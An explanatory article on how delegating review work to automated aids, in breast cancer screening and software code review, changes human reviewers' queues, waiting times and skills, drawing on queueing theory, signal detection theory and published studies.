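# How delegating review work to automation affects a human reviewer's queue and skill

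## Review queues, delegation and how they are measured

A review queue is a set of cases awaiting a person's decision, such as whether a mammogram shows signs of cancer, a post breaks a platform's rules, an insurer should pay a claim, or a code change should be merged. Delegation means handing all or part of that decision to an automated aid. Two fields of research bear on its effects. Queueing theory, a branch of operations research, covers how many cases pile up and how long they wait. Human-factors research, much of it about cockpits and control rooms, examines how people check automated work and how automation affects their own ability to do that work.

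### One case, without an aid and with one

Germany's breast screening programme is a convenient example because a binding national guideline sets out each step. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A woman between 50 and 69 attends, staff take four images, and two radiologists read them independently. The case ends there unless at least one of them sees something suspicious, in which case it goes to a consensus conference of at least the two readers and a head radiologist. If the suspicion remains after the conference, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound or MRI. Of the 461,818 women in the study, 11.8% had a consensus conference, 4.2% came back for tests and 0.6% turned out to have cancer. The typical case is therefore normal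 and leaves the queue after two short readings.

The 12 sites in the study also had a commercial aid, Vara MG, which radiologists could use or ignore for each examination. The aid scores the images before anyone opens them. Examinations with very low scores are tagged "normal" in the worklist, though a radiologist still reads every one. Examinations with very high scores are not flagged at first. The radiologist reads the images unaided, and an alert (the "safety net") appears only if he or she calls them unsuspicious. The alert outlines the suspect region, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the suggestion. Among the 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with the aid, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for an alert, and radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 of those.

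The aid leaves every case in the queue. It attaches information to cases and adds a step to fewer than one in a hundred. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the effect of a different rule, under which nobody would read examinations tagged "normal". With the same software, that rule would have removed 56.7% of cases from the queue.

### Four forms of delegation

In that hypothetical arrangement the aid decides some cases alone. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies and found two versions. In a "gate-keeper" design, the aid closes the lowest-risk cases as normal and people read everything else. In a "decision-referral" design, the aid also recalls the highest-risk women with no human reading. Every study of these two designs in the review was a simulation on past examinations. In both designs, someone has to set an escalation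 threshold, the level of estimated risk above which a case goes to a person. Delegation is attractive in screening because more than 99% of mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. For chest X-rays, the evidence review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* put the average share of cases that an aid could handle alone at 42.3%. The share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across studies, mostly because of who was in each sample. Practice guidance is more conservative. *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Society of Breast Imaging, treats the aid as optional and lets the radiologist overrule it without giving reasons in the report.

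An aid can also sort cases by risk and leave every decision to people. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the aid scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The German "normal" tag is a milder version, since it changes what the reader knows about a case but not how many people read it. Sossavi and colleagues use "triage" both for sorting cases and for deciding them without a person. The difference is large for the reviewer, because a person still looks at every case when the aid only sorts.

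Outside imaging, the commonest arrangement is probably the draft for checking. The aid writes a reply to a customer, a piece of code or a recommended ruling, and a person examines it before it goes out. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, write the human time that such a case uses as

T = r + M·R

where r is the time spent checking, M equals 1 if an error escapes the check and causes more work (0 otherwise), and R is the time that the later correction takes. The M·R term is rework. It is easy to leave out of the accounts, since it turns up later and often on someone else's desk. Mammography has a partial equivalent, in which marks on the image point to suspicious areas during the reading while the radiologist makes the whole decision.

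Finally, an aid used as a second reader gives its own verdict on the whole case, and a rule combines that verdict with the human one. The effect on workload depends heavily on this rule. Under arbitration, another radiologist reviews any case on which the aid and the first radiologist disagree. Under an "either-positive" rule, a positive verdict from either is enough to recall the woman. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) studied one aid in one Scottish service and modelled 17 ways of using it. In the live version, the aid came after two human readers, and any case where it alone favoured recall went back for another human review. This added 1,345 reviews among 10,889 women and led to 55 recalls and the detection of 11 additional cancers. In several simulated versions, the aid reduced the number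 of human readings by replacing the second radiologist whenever it agreed with the first that no recall was needed. The German safety net is also a form of second reading, with the added requirement that the human commits to an answer first.

All four forms are ways of delegating review, which people often confuse with delegating production. Bartolucci and Vivo imagine a software team that adopts a coding assistant. The first quarterly report shows more code and more completed tickets. Six months later, the review queue is longer, bug-fix requests have grown, and senior engineers spend more of their time reading code that had looked fine. The example is hypothetical, but it illustrates how a tool that helps people write code gives reviewers more cases but does not by itself help them review. A company may well use the same model for both writing and reviewing, in which case a figure for "time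 saved by AI" could refer to either.

### Measuring the queue

The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of cases entering the queue per unit of time. The service time is the human time that one case uses, including any later correction; call its mean m. Capacity, C, is the amount of reviewing time available per unit of calendar time. Bartolucci and Vivo stress that C should count only the scarce layer of people who can actually do the reviewing, which is often much smaller than the headcount. Utilisation is then

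ρ = λm / C

and the queue is stable, meaning that its backlog does not grow without limit, when ρ is below 1.

Norwegian figures show how this works out. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, counted 247,122 screening examinations in 2024, each with two readers. The median reading took 25 seconds and the mean was 41, after they had dropped readings of over ten minutes on the assumption that something had interrupted the radiologist. For planning they rounded up generously: one minute per reader, five minutes for each of (on average) 2.5 radiologists when a case goes to consensus, and an hour of one radiologist's time when a woman is recalled. Consensus took in 7.2% of cases and recall 3.2%. The mean service time is therefore

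2 + (0.072 × 12.5) + (0.032 × 60) ≈ 4.8 minutes.

Most women need two minutes of radiologist time, but the average is more than four minutes, mainly because about one in thirty needs an hour.

This comes to roughly 19,850 hours a year, or just under 16 full-time positions if a working year is 180 days of seven hours, as Hovda and colleagues assume. In practice, the radiologists fit screening in among their other duties. If the programme instead set aside 17 positions for the work, utilisation would be about 0.93 and the queue would be stable. With 15 positions, utilisation would be about 1.05 and the backlog would grow by some 950 hours of work every year, regardless of the order in which the radiologists took the cases.

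Textbook queueing models treat the server as idle whenever the queue is empty, but a reviewer may be doing other work. *Modeling Supervisory Control in the Air Defense Warfare Domain with Queueing Theory* (DiVita, Morris and Osga, 2005) addresses the same problem for naval operators, who turn to other displays when no task is waiting. It uses the "vacationing server" model, in which the server may be away when a case arrives and finishes the other job before coming back. In the paper's simplest version, the average length of an absence is added to the average wait.

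Little's law connects the size of a queue to the time that cases spend in it:

L = λW

In Little's law, L is the average number of cases in the system and W is the average time a case spends there, from arrival to decision. If a claims team receives 40 claims a day and a claim takes six days on average, then an average of 240 claims are open. A manager who knows that 240 claims are open and 40 arrive daily can divide 240 by 40 to get the six-day average without timing any claims.

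Little's law has a short proof. Suppose N cases arrive during a period T that starts and ends with an empty queue, and together they spend a total time A in the queue. The average number of cases present (A/T) then equals the arrival rate (N/T) times the average time per case (A/N). John Little proved the long-run version in 1961. In *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, Little (2011) gives the physical reason, which is that a case counted in the queue is at that same moment adding to its own waiting time. He also shows that the law holds even if the queue doesn't start or end empty, and regardless of the order in which cases are served.

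The law also holds for parts of the system. The MIT-hosted textbook section *Some Important Relationships in Queueing Theory* applies it to the waiting line alone. If a claim waits five of its six days before anyone starts work on it, 200 of the 240 open claims are untouched. The law cannot predict the wait from the utilisation. That takes a separate waiting-time formula, which also depends on how much service times vary.

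### Measuring the reviewer

A fast queue is not much use if the decisions are bad. Signal detection theory sorts decisions by whether the case was faulty. Flagging a faulty case, such as a scan that shows cancer, a fraudulent claim or code with a bug, is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound case is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the reviewer flags.

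Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate measures skill by itself, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, and that the reviewer flags the case when this impression passes a personal cut-off, called the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recount a 1949 report by the president of the Radiological Society of North America that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which nobody could explain at the time. The theory later explained part of the disagreement by showing that the radiologists had different criteria.

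The measure d′ separates the ability to tell faulty from sound cases (sensitivity) from the readiness to raise an alarm:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of case apart. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example with a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2.0. If the same reviewer becomes stricter about raising alarms and moves the criterion up by one standard deviation, the hit rate drops to 0.69 and the false-alarm rate to 0.07. The z values are then 0.5 and −1.5, so d′ is still 2.0, but someone looking only at the hit rate would conclude that the reviewer had got much worse.

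This separation of d′ from the criterion depends on the reviewer's impressions of faulty and sound cases both being normally distributed with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption of equal spread as particularly doubtful, and when it fails, d′ changes with the criterion.

Hit rates are also difficult to compute in practice because they require knowing how many cases were missed. In screening, misses come to light only when a woman develops symptoms between rounds. De Vries and colleagues did not yet have the three-year follow-up they needed, so they could not establish the true sensitivity of either the radiologists or the aid. Many screening studies therefore report cancers found and recalls per thousand women. These are reasonable measures of a service, but they also depend on how many of the women have cancer. If the service uses an aid, the figures describe the combined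 performance of the reviewer and the aid, so measuring the reviewer's unaided performance requires a separate test.

### Where the question came from

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the central worry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), with chemical plants and flight decks in mind. She describes a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks and tends to include the hardest ones. Bainbridge writes that "taking away the easy parts" of a job can make its difficult parts more difficult.

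Practice links the two halves of Bainbridge's argument. Control skills fade without use, and people retrieve knowledge less well when they seldom use it, so a once-expert operator who has spent months monitoring may be a novice again when they have to take over. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. She drew on a handful of studies of people supervising continuous processes. Whether reviewers of separate cases lose skill in the same way has to be tested directly, and the evidence on it is much more recent.

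Bainbridge mostly treated automation as something a task either has or lacks. An older scale ranked it at ten levels along a single dimension. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides it by function into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can set each function anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The paper's premise that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" was close to Bainbridge's.

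The four forms of delegation fit this scheme fairly well. Sorting by risk automates analysis and leaves the choice to a person. A draft that a person checks automates part of the choice, and an aid that closes cases on its own automates both the choice and the action. The second reader fits least well, because Parasuraman and colleagues divide a task into functions, and a second reader duplicates a function that a person already performs.

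## How delegation changes the load on the queue and the wait

Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard queueing model to find out when delegation shortens the wait and when it lengthens it. In the model, a single team receives cases at rate λ. A share x of them goes to the aid first, and each of these drafted cases takes r + M·R of human time (checking plus any rework). People handle the rest from start to finish. The numbers in their worked example are illustrative and don't come from any workplace.

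### Checking time plus rework

A manual case takes τ_H hours on average. The average for a delegated case is

τ_A = r + p(r)·μ_R

where p(r) is the probability that an error escapes a check of length r, and μ_R is the average correction time. In the worked example a manual case takes 1 hour, a check takes half an hour, and 15% of delegated cases contain an error that escapes. The average delegated case takes 0.85 hours, which implies that a correction takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes. So 85% of delegated cases take half as long as a manual one, and the other 15% take nearly three times as long.

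Delegation reduces the team's load only if τ_A is below τ_H. The aid's drafting time isn't part of this condition because it isn't human time. Cutting it from two minutes to two seconds saves the reviewers nothing if they still spend half an hour checking and still miss 15% of cases. The escape rate matters much more. If it rose from 15% to a little over 21%, the average delegated case would take a full hour and delegation would no longer save time. A manager who looked only at typical cases would not notice the change, because the typical delegated case would still take 30 minutes.

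Longer checks catch more errors, with diminishing returns. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that

p(r) = p_∞ + (p_0 − p_∞)·e^(−κr)

Here p_0 is the error rate with no check, p_∞ is the rate that remains however long the reviewer looks, and κ measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. An extra minute of checking lowers the total load as long as it prevents more than a minute of expected rework, which means κ(p_0 − p_∞)·e^(−κr)·μ_R > 1. Past that point, more checking adds to the queue, though it may still be worthwhile because escaped errors hurt customers or patients.

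### Why the wait can grow while the average falls

With a share x delegated, the mean service time is m = (1 − x)τ_H + xτ_A, and utilisation is λm/C as before. The average wait before anyone starts on a case comes from the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s:

W = λq / (2C(C − λm))

The quantity q is the average of the squared service time. It equals m²(1 + c²), where c² is the squared coefficient of variation (the variance divided by the square of the mean). Two teams with the same average service time can therefore have different waits if one team's service times vary more.

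The formula is easiest to derive with C = 1, when the team supplies one hour of attention per hour. A new case first waits for the case in progress to finish. It is twice as likely to arrive during a two-hour case as during a one-hour case, and it then waits twice as long, since on average half of the current case remains. Doubling the length of a case therefore quadruples its contribution to the wait, which is why service time is squared in the formula. The unfinished work on the current case averages λq/2. The new case must also wait for the cases already in line. By Little's law there are λW of them, each needing m hours, so they add λmW = ρW. The total wait is W = λq/2 + ρW, so W = λq / (2(1 − ρ)).

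In the worked example, service times vary much more for delegated work (c² = 1.25) than for manual work (c² = 0.10). As a result, q is about 1.63 for delegated work and 1.10 for manual work, even though delegated work has the lower mean. The 15% of delegated cases with an escaped error account for about 87% of the delegated q.

| Cases arriving per hour | Manual utilisation | Delegated utilisation | Manual wait (hours) | Delegated wait (hours) |
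|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 1.74 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 4.95 | 3.11 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.94 | no limit | 13.8 |

At half a case per hour, delegating everything to an automated aid cuts the average human time by 15% but lengthens the wait by almost 30%. Bartolucci and Vivo call this combination the "variance wedge". At 0.9 cases per hour, the same aid with the same error rate shortens the wait by more than a third.

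The reversal happens because delegation changes both parts of the formula. It increases the unfinished work that a new case runs into by about 48%, whatever the arrival rate, but it also increases spare capacity, 1 − ρ, by which the formula divides. At 0.5 cases per hour, spare capacity rises from 0.50 to 0.575, which is not enough to offset the 48%. At 0.9, it rises from 0.10 to 0.235, which is far more than enough. The two effects balance at about 0.76 cases per hour. An aid that saves a little time on average therefore shortens the wait when a team is nearly overwhelmed but can lengthen it when the team has time to spare.

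The penalty at low load is smaller than it first looks, however, because W leaves out the time people spend on the case itself. Including it, a case at 0.5 arrivals per hour takes 1.55 hours from arrival to completion under manual handling and 1.56 hours under delegation. Delegation makes the total time longer only at arrival rates between about 0.48 and 0.67 cases per hour, and never by much more than a minute. In this example, the variance wedge mostly moves time from handling to waiting, but a heavier tail of rework would make it more serious.

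### How much to delegate when the queue is overloaded

At 1.1 cases per hour, the manual queue is unstable. Delegation can stabilise it by bringing the average load, λm, below C. Solving for x gives the minimum share that the team must delegate:

x_c = (λτ_H − C) / (λ(τ_H − τ_A))

The numerator is the excess work arriving per hour, and the denominator is the work the team would save per hour by delegating everything. In the example, the fraction is 0.10 / 0.165, or about 61%. Above roughly 1.18 cases per hour, the queue grows even with full delegation, because each case still needs 0.85 hours of human time.

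A manager who treated x_c as a target and delegated slightly more than 61% would have a stable queue, but people would still wait for days. The formula gives an average wait of about 109 hours at 65% delegation, about 26 hours at 80%, and just under 14 hours at 100%.

The threshold also depends heavily on whether the team counts rework. Suppose it records only the half hour of checking as the time spent on a delegated case. Under the formula, delegating 18% of cases would then appear to be enough. If the corrections later return to the same team, true utilisation at 18% is about 1.07, and the backlog grows by nearly three hours of work in every 40-hour week. If the corrections go to another department, the team's own queue settles, but that department's queue grows.

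### How far the assumptions hold

The model treats a team of ten as one reviewer who works ten times as fast. Bartolucci and Vivo regard a version with separate junior and senior stages as one of the most important extensions. Their figures suggest why. Suppose juniors supply 70% of the team's capacity and do all the checking, while seniors supply 30% and do all the corrections. At 0.9 cases per hour, the juniors' utilisation is 0.64 but the seniors' is 1.05, so the queue for corrections keeps growing. The pooled model misses this because it gives only the team's overall utilisation, which is 0.77.

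*When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models separate stages instead of a single pool. AI workers produce outputs, an AI "judge" screens some of them, and people must approve everything before release. An output that fails at either stage goes back to the AI workers. In an invented example, 60% of outputs are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Without the judge, people read 1.67 outputs for every one they approve. With it, they read 1.15, a fall of 31%. But the AI workers must produce 1.85 outputs per approval instead of 1.67, because the judge wrongly sends some good ones back.

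Whether that trade is worth making depends on which resource is scarce. Lin and Zhang show that when reviewers are the bottleneck, the organisation should screen as much as it can. When the AI workers are the bottleneck, it should screen less, even if the judge then sits idle, because unnecessary rework displaces new output. When reviewers have plenty of time, outputs should skip the judge. These results concern throughput, the rate at which work gets finished. They don't cover how long a case waits, so the Pollaczek–Khinchine results are still needed for that.

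When cases are identical and routed at random, partial delegation is never the best choice. In a stable queue, if delegating the first 10% of cases shortens the wait, so does delegating each further 10%. The best share is therefore everything or nothing, except at the exact point where the two waits are equal. Bartolucci and Vivo prove this by showing that whether delegation shortens or lengthens the wait doesn't depend on the share delegated. They also note that the result no longer holds when some cases suit the aid better than others, since a team can then delegate the suitable ones and keep the rest. The all-or-nothing result probably reflects the simplified model, since few real services would route cases at random.

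The model also assumes that a team checks and corrects each case in one unbroken stretch. In practice, a bug or complaint tends to come back weeks later as a new item. This affects the wait because two separate jobs delay other people less than one long job of the same total length. If corrections returned at random, independent times, the same figures would give a wait of about 0.55 hours at 0.5 cases per hour, practically the same as for manual work. Delegation would begin to shorten the wait at about 0.52 cases per hour instead of 0.76. A case that came back would wait twice, but the average load, and therefore the stability threshold, would not change.

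Bursts of arrivals have a similar effect. The formula above assumes that cases arrive independently at random, but real cases often cluster around deadlines and product releases. A common approximation by the mathematician John Kingman replaces the 1 in (1 + c²) with the squared variation of the gaps between arrivals. Bartolucci and Vivo expect bursts to make the variance wedge worse, but the approximation gives the opposite result with their figures. If the squared variation of the gaps is 2, the waits at 0.5 cases per hour are 1.05 hours for manual work and 1.02 for delegated work. Bursts lengthen both waits, and the lower average load of delegated work then outweighs its uneven service times. The approximation is most accurate near full capacity, so these half-load figures are rough.

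Of the model's assumptions, fixed review effort has the clearest evidence against it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, over 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, their line-by-line comments fell by 22%, and they took 3.5 times as long to respond. Over the same period, approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell, and the AI-written changes did not become smaller. The reviewers seem to have spent less effort per case while cases waited longer. In the model, this means r falls and p(r) rises, so some of the load removed from checking may return as rework. Bartolucci and Vivo also derive a rule under which congested reviewers check fewer drafts, but the results above hold r constant.

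### When delegating review brings in more cases

The model treats λ as fixed, but an aid that makes review quicker or easier to get may attract more submissions. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied this among volunteer-run software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Contributors there propose changes as "pull requests", and a maintainer decides whether to merge each one. In February 2025 GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests but leaves the decision to the maintainer.

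The study compared 689 maintainers who began using the aid with 1,902 with no recorded use of it. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Human-written submissions jumped in the first month and later fell below those of the comparison group. Submissions from automated accounts, most of them simple rule-based bots, kept rising. The aid was associated with slightly faster merging of human-written changes and slower merging of the bots' changes.

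A 10% rise in arrivals is enough to matter near capacity. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, full delegation at 0.9 cases per hour cuts the wait from 4.95 hours to 3.11. If it also raises arrivals to 0.99 per hour, the wait becomes 5.08 hours, slightly longer than without the aid. The causal evidence is not conclusive, because maintainers chose when to start using Copilot Reviewer and some may have started when they expected a busy period. The study left out each maintainer's first pull request with the aid, which reduces this problem but can't remove it entirely.

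### Code review after AI coding tools

Delegating production raises arrivals to the queue much more directly, and researchers have measured this best in software. Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, said on the podcast AI & I that AI agents created 17 million pull requests on the site in March 2026. That figure measures supply and is weak evidence of how much work reached any particular reviewer.

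The most detailed evidence on reviewers comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

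In the queueing model's terms, λ tripled and C rose by half. If the human time per pull request had stayed the same, the backlog would have kept growing for any review team that started with a utilisation above about 0.48. The company avoided this by cutting the human time per pull request. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a "substantive" human review, meaning one with a written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%.

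Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of how much reviewing people did. The number of pull requests with any human review rose about 2.4-fold, but the number with a substantive review rose only about 1.7-fold, not far from the growth in the number of reviewers. It seems that each person could do a roughly fixed amount of careful reviewing, and that the additional pull requests got a silent approval or no human review.

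He and colleagues also measured the time from the first work on a change to its merging. The threshold for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. Among pull requests with a substantive human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall threshold therefore fell mainly because more pull requests skipped substantive human review. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They went through no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers spent longer reading them or took longer to get to them.

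If the thinner review had let many more errors through, rework should have increased. He et al. found no sign of a sudden increase. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring about the M·R term, though these measures miss problems that develop slowly, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, so its rise in volume is probably larger than at most firms.

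Meta faced the same pressure at a larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that code changes per developer rose 51% in a year and that lines per human-submitted change rose 106%. If both figures apply to the same developers, the amount of code to read per developer roughly tripled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of reviews pending. Meta responded by letting an automated system approve changes that it scored as low-risk, and the system had merged more than 331,000 of them by the time of the paper. For a change that nobody reads, r is zero and people spend time only on rework. Engineers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the automated review, since the system was designed to pick the safest changes.

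Broader sources give similar but weaker evidence. In Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026*, data from 22,000 developers show median review time up about fivefold and 31% more pull requests merging without any review. Faros sells software analytics, and, as *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) explains, the report compares each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, so the figures also include the effects of anything else that changed in between. In a survey of 239 people, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 77.8% had seen more pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common. An earlier study of open-source projects, *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), found a smaller change after GitHub introduced its Copilot coding assistant. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own code output fell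 by 19%. They also did the extra rework that new code needed to meet the projects' standards. A single pooled C leaves out this senior-reviewer bottleneck.

Using AI for reviewing as well does not seem to have solved the problem so far. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company and interviewed another 24. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of those who answered that question and easier for 22%. Most respondents already used AI for reviewing, and 68% of those asked said it made their reviews faster. Yet those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up, and on average reported slightly more. One likely reason is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI; one interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour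 day. Only about 9% of invited developers responded, and those with complaints about review may have been more likely to do so. Still, reviewers can find it harder to keep up even when each review is faster, if more reviews arrive. If AI cut the human time per review by 15%, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a rise of about 18% in arrivals would return utilisation to its original level.

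## Which cases are left for the reviewer

In Bartolucci and Vivo's main model, cases go to the aid at random, but real triage is selective. An aid that closes cases takes the ones that look most clearly normal, which a person would usually have dealt with quickly. The remaining cases take longer on average, and a larger share of them contain a real problem. Breast screening has the best evidence on both changes, because screening programmes record what happened to each woman and one large study also timed the readings.

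### The German study

That study, PRAIM, by Eisemann and colleagues, compared German screening with and without an optional aid. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the aid's viewing software, so the comparison was not randomised. A woman was in the aided group if at least one of her two readers filed the report with that software. For more than half of the group, only one reader did.

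Radiologists found cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women in the aided group and 5.7 per 1,000 in the unaided group, while recalling about the same number (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). These figures are adjusted for who read the scan and whether the aid had tagged it "normal". The adjustment matters because some radiologists read the normal-tagged scans in the aid's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left the unaided group with more than its share of suspicious scans. They switched for practical reasons, such as the lack of a zoom function in the aid's viewer for part of the study. Several alternative analyses gave similar results, though an observational study can't rule out every other difference between the groups.

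The raw counts from the aided group show how much the two kinds of case differ.

| | Tagged normal | All other scans |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 154,891 | 105,848 |
| Mean reading time | 39 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Went to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 23.0% |
| Led to a recall | 1.2% | 9.2% |
| Cancers found | 20 (1 in 7,745) | 1,659 (1 in 64) |

Before sorting, about 1 scan in 155 led to a cancer diagnosis. If the normal-tagged scans left the queue, a radiologist would come across cancer more than twice as often among the remaining scans. The table includes only detected cancers, so the normal-tagged scans may well have contained more than 20 cancers.

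### How much time the easy cases take

The median reading took 16 seconds for a scan tagged normal, 30 seconds for one with no tag or alert, and 99 seconds for one with a safety-net alert. Total time depends on the means, though. Normal-tagged scans made up 59.4% of the aided group, so the average scan took

(0.594 × 39) + (0.406 × 67) = 23.2 + 27.2 = 50.4 seconds.

The normal-tagged scans account for 23.2 of those 50.4 seconds, so removing them would cut the number of cases by 59% but the reading time by only about 46%.

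The remaining scans would take 67 seconds on average instead of 50, so a radiologist would read 54 scans an hour instead of 71 without having slowed down. A manager who didn't know the mix had changed might conclude that the aid had made people slower, or might cut staff too far. If the readers start with a utilisation of 0.80 and the service cuts reading capacity by 59% to match the drop in cases, utilisation rises to 0.80 × 0.540 / 0.406, or about 1.06, and the backlog grows without limit.

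The saving shrinks again when consensus conferences and recalls are included, because most of them come from the harder scans. A rough estimate uses two readings per scan at the German averages, plus the times that Hovda and colleagues allowed in Norway for a consensus discussion (12.5 minutes of radiologist time) and a recall (an hour). On those figures, the normal-tagged scans use about 27% of all radiologist time. The mean service time is 10.6 minutes for the remaining cases, compared with 5.9 minutes for the full mix.

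The 46% figure may understate the saving compared with an unaided service, because the tag itself may have sped up reading. The aid's viewer had a separate tab that showed normal-tagged scans one after another for quick reading, so some of the gap between 39 and 67 seconds may come from the tag and not from the scans. Eisemann and colleagues could not time readings in the unaided group. If the tag explained the whole gap, the same scans would have taken 67 seconds each without the aid, and removing them would save 59% compared with an unaided service. The true saving against that baseline is probably between 46% and 59%.

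Eisemann and colleagues also recalculated their results as if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the unaided group, while recalls were 15.0% lower and consensus conferences 19.4% lower. Detection hardly changed because the aided group would have lost only 20 of its 1,679 cancers, compared with the 204 that radiologists found after accepting a safety-net alert. Recalls fell because 1,905 of them had come from normal-tagged scans, about 95 for each cancer found in those scans. Among the other scans, radiologists recalled about six women per cancer.

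This is encouraging, but the calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did when the easy ones were still included. It also can't count cancers in the tagged scans that both the aid and the radiologists missed.

### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial avoided the problem of radiologists choosing their own scans by randomly assigning 105,934 women to screening with an aid or to standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The developer had calibrated the aid to give each of its ten risk scores to about a tenth of scans. In the trial, 7.2% of scans got the top score of 10 and so had two readings instead of one.

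Radiologists could see the score before they opened the scan. For scores of 8 and above, the aid could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to turn these marks on only after looking for themselves. They were also told to recall the women in about the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they were clearly still using their own judgement.

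The aided group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the control group's 109,692. This widely quoted "workload" figure is based on the number of readings, so a ten-second glance counts the same as a five-minute examination. The readings avoided were second readings of lower-risk scans, which were probably quicker than average, so total reading time probably fell by less than 44%.

The figure also excludes the work that follows a reading. The aided group had 2,023 consensus meetings and 1,110 recalls, slightly more than the control group's 1,958 and 1,027. Assuming the Norwegian planning times and two radiologists in each consensus meeting, total radiologist time falls from about 3,180 hours to 2,470, a reduction of about 22%, or half the headline figure.

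The effect on a whole department is smaller still. Hovda and colleagues calculate that reading screening mammograms takes only 9% of the working time of Norway's breast radiologists, who also examine women with symptoms. Replacing one of the two readers in every case would free 4.5% of their time. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5% as a result, the extra recalls would take more time than the aid saved.

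MASAI's results on accuracy are stronger. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the aid and 5.0 without it, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 per 1,000 women with the aid and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, but this just meets the trial's requirement of ruling out a 20% increase. Sensitivity, here the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with the aid and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

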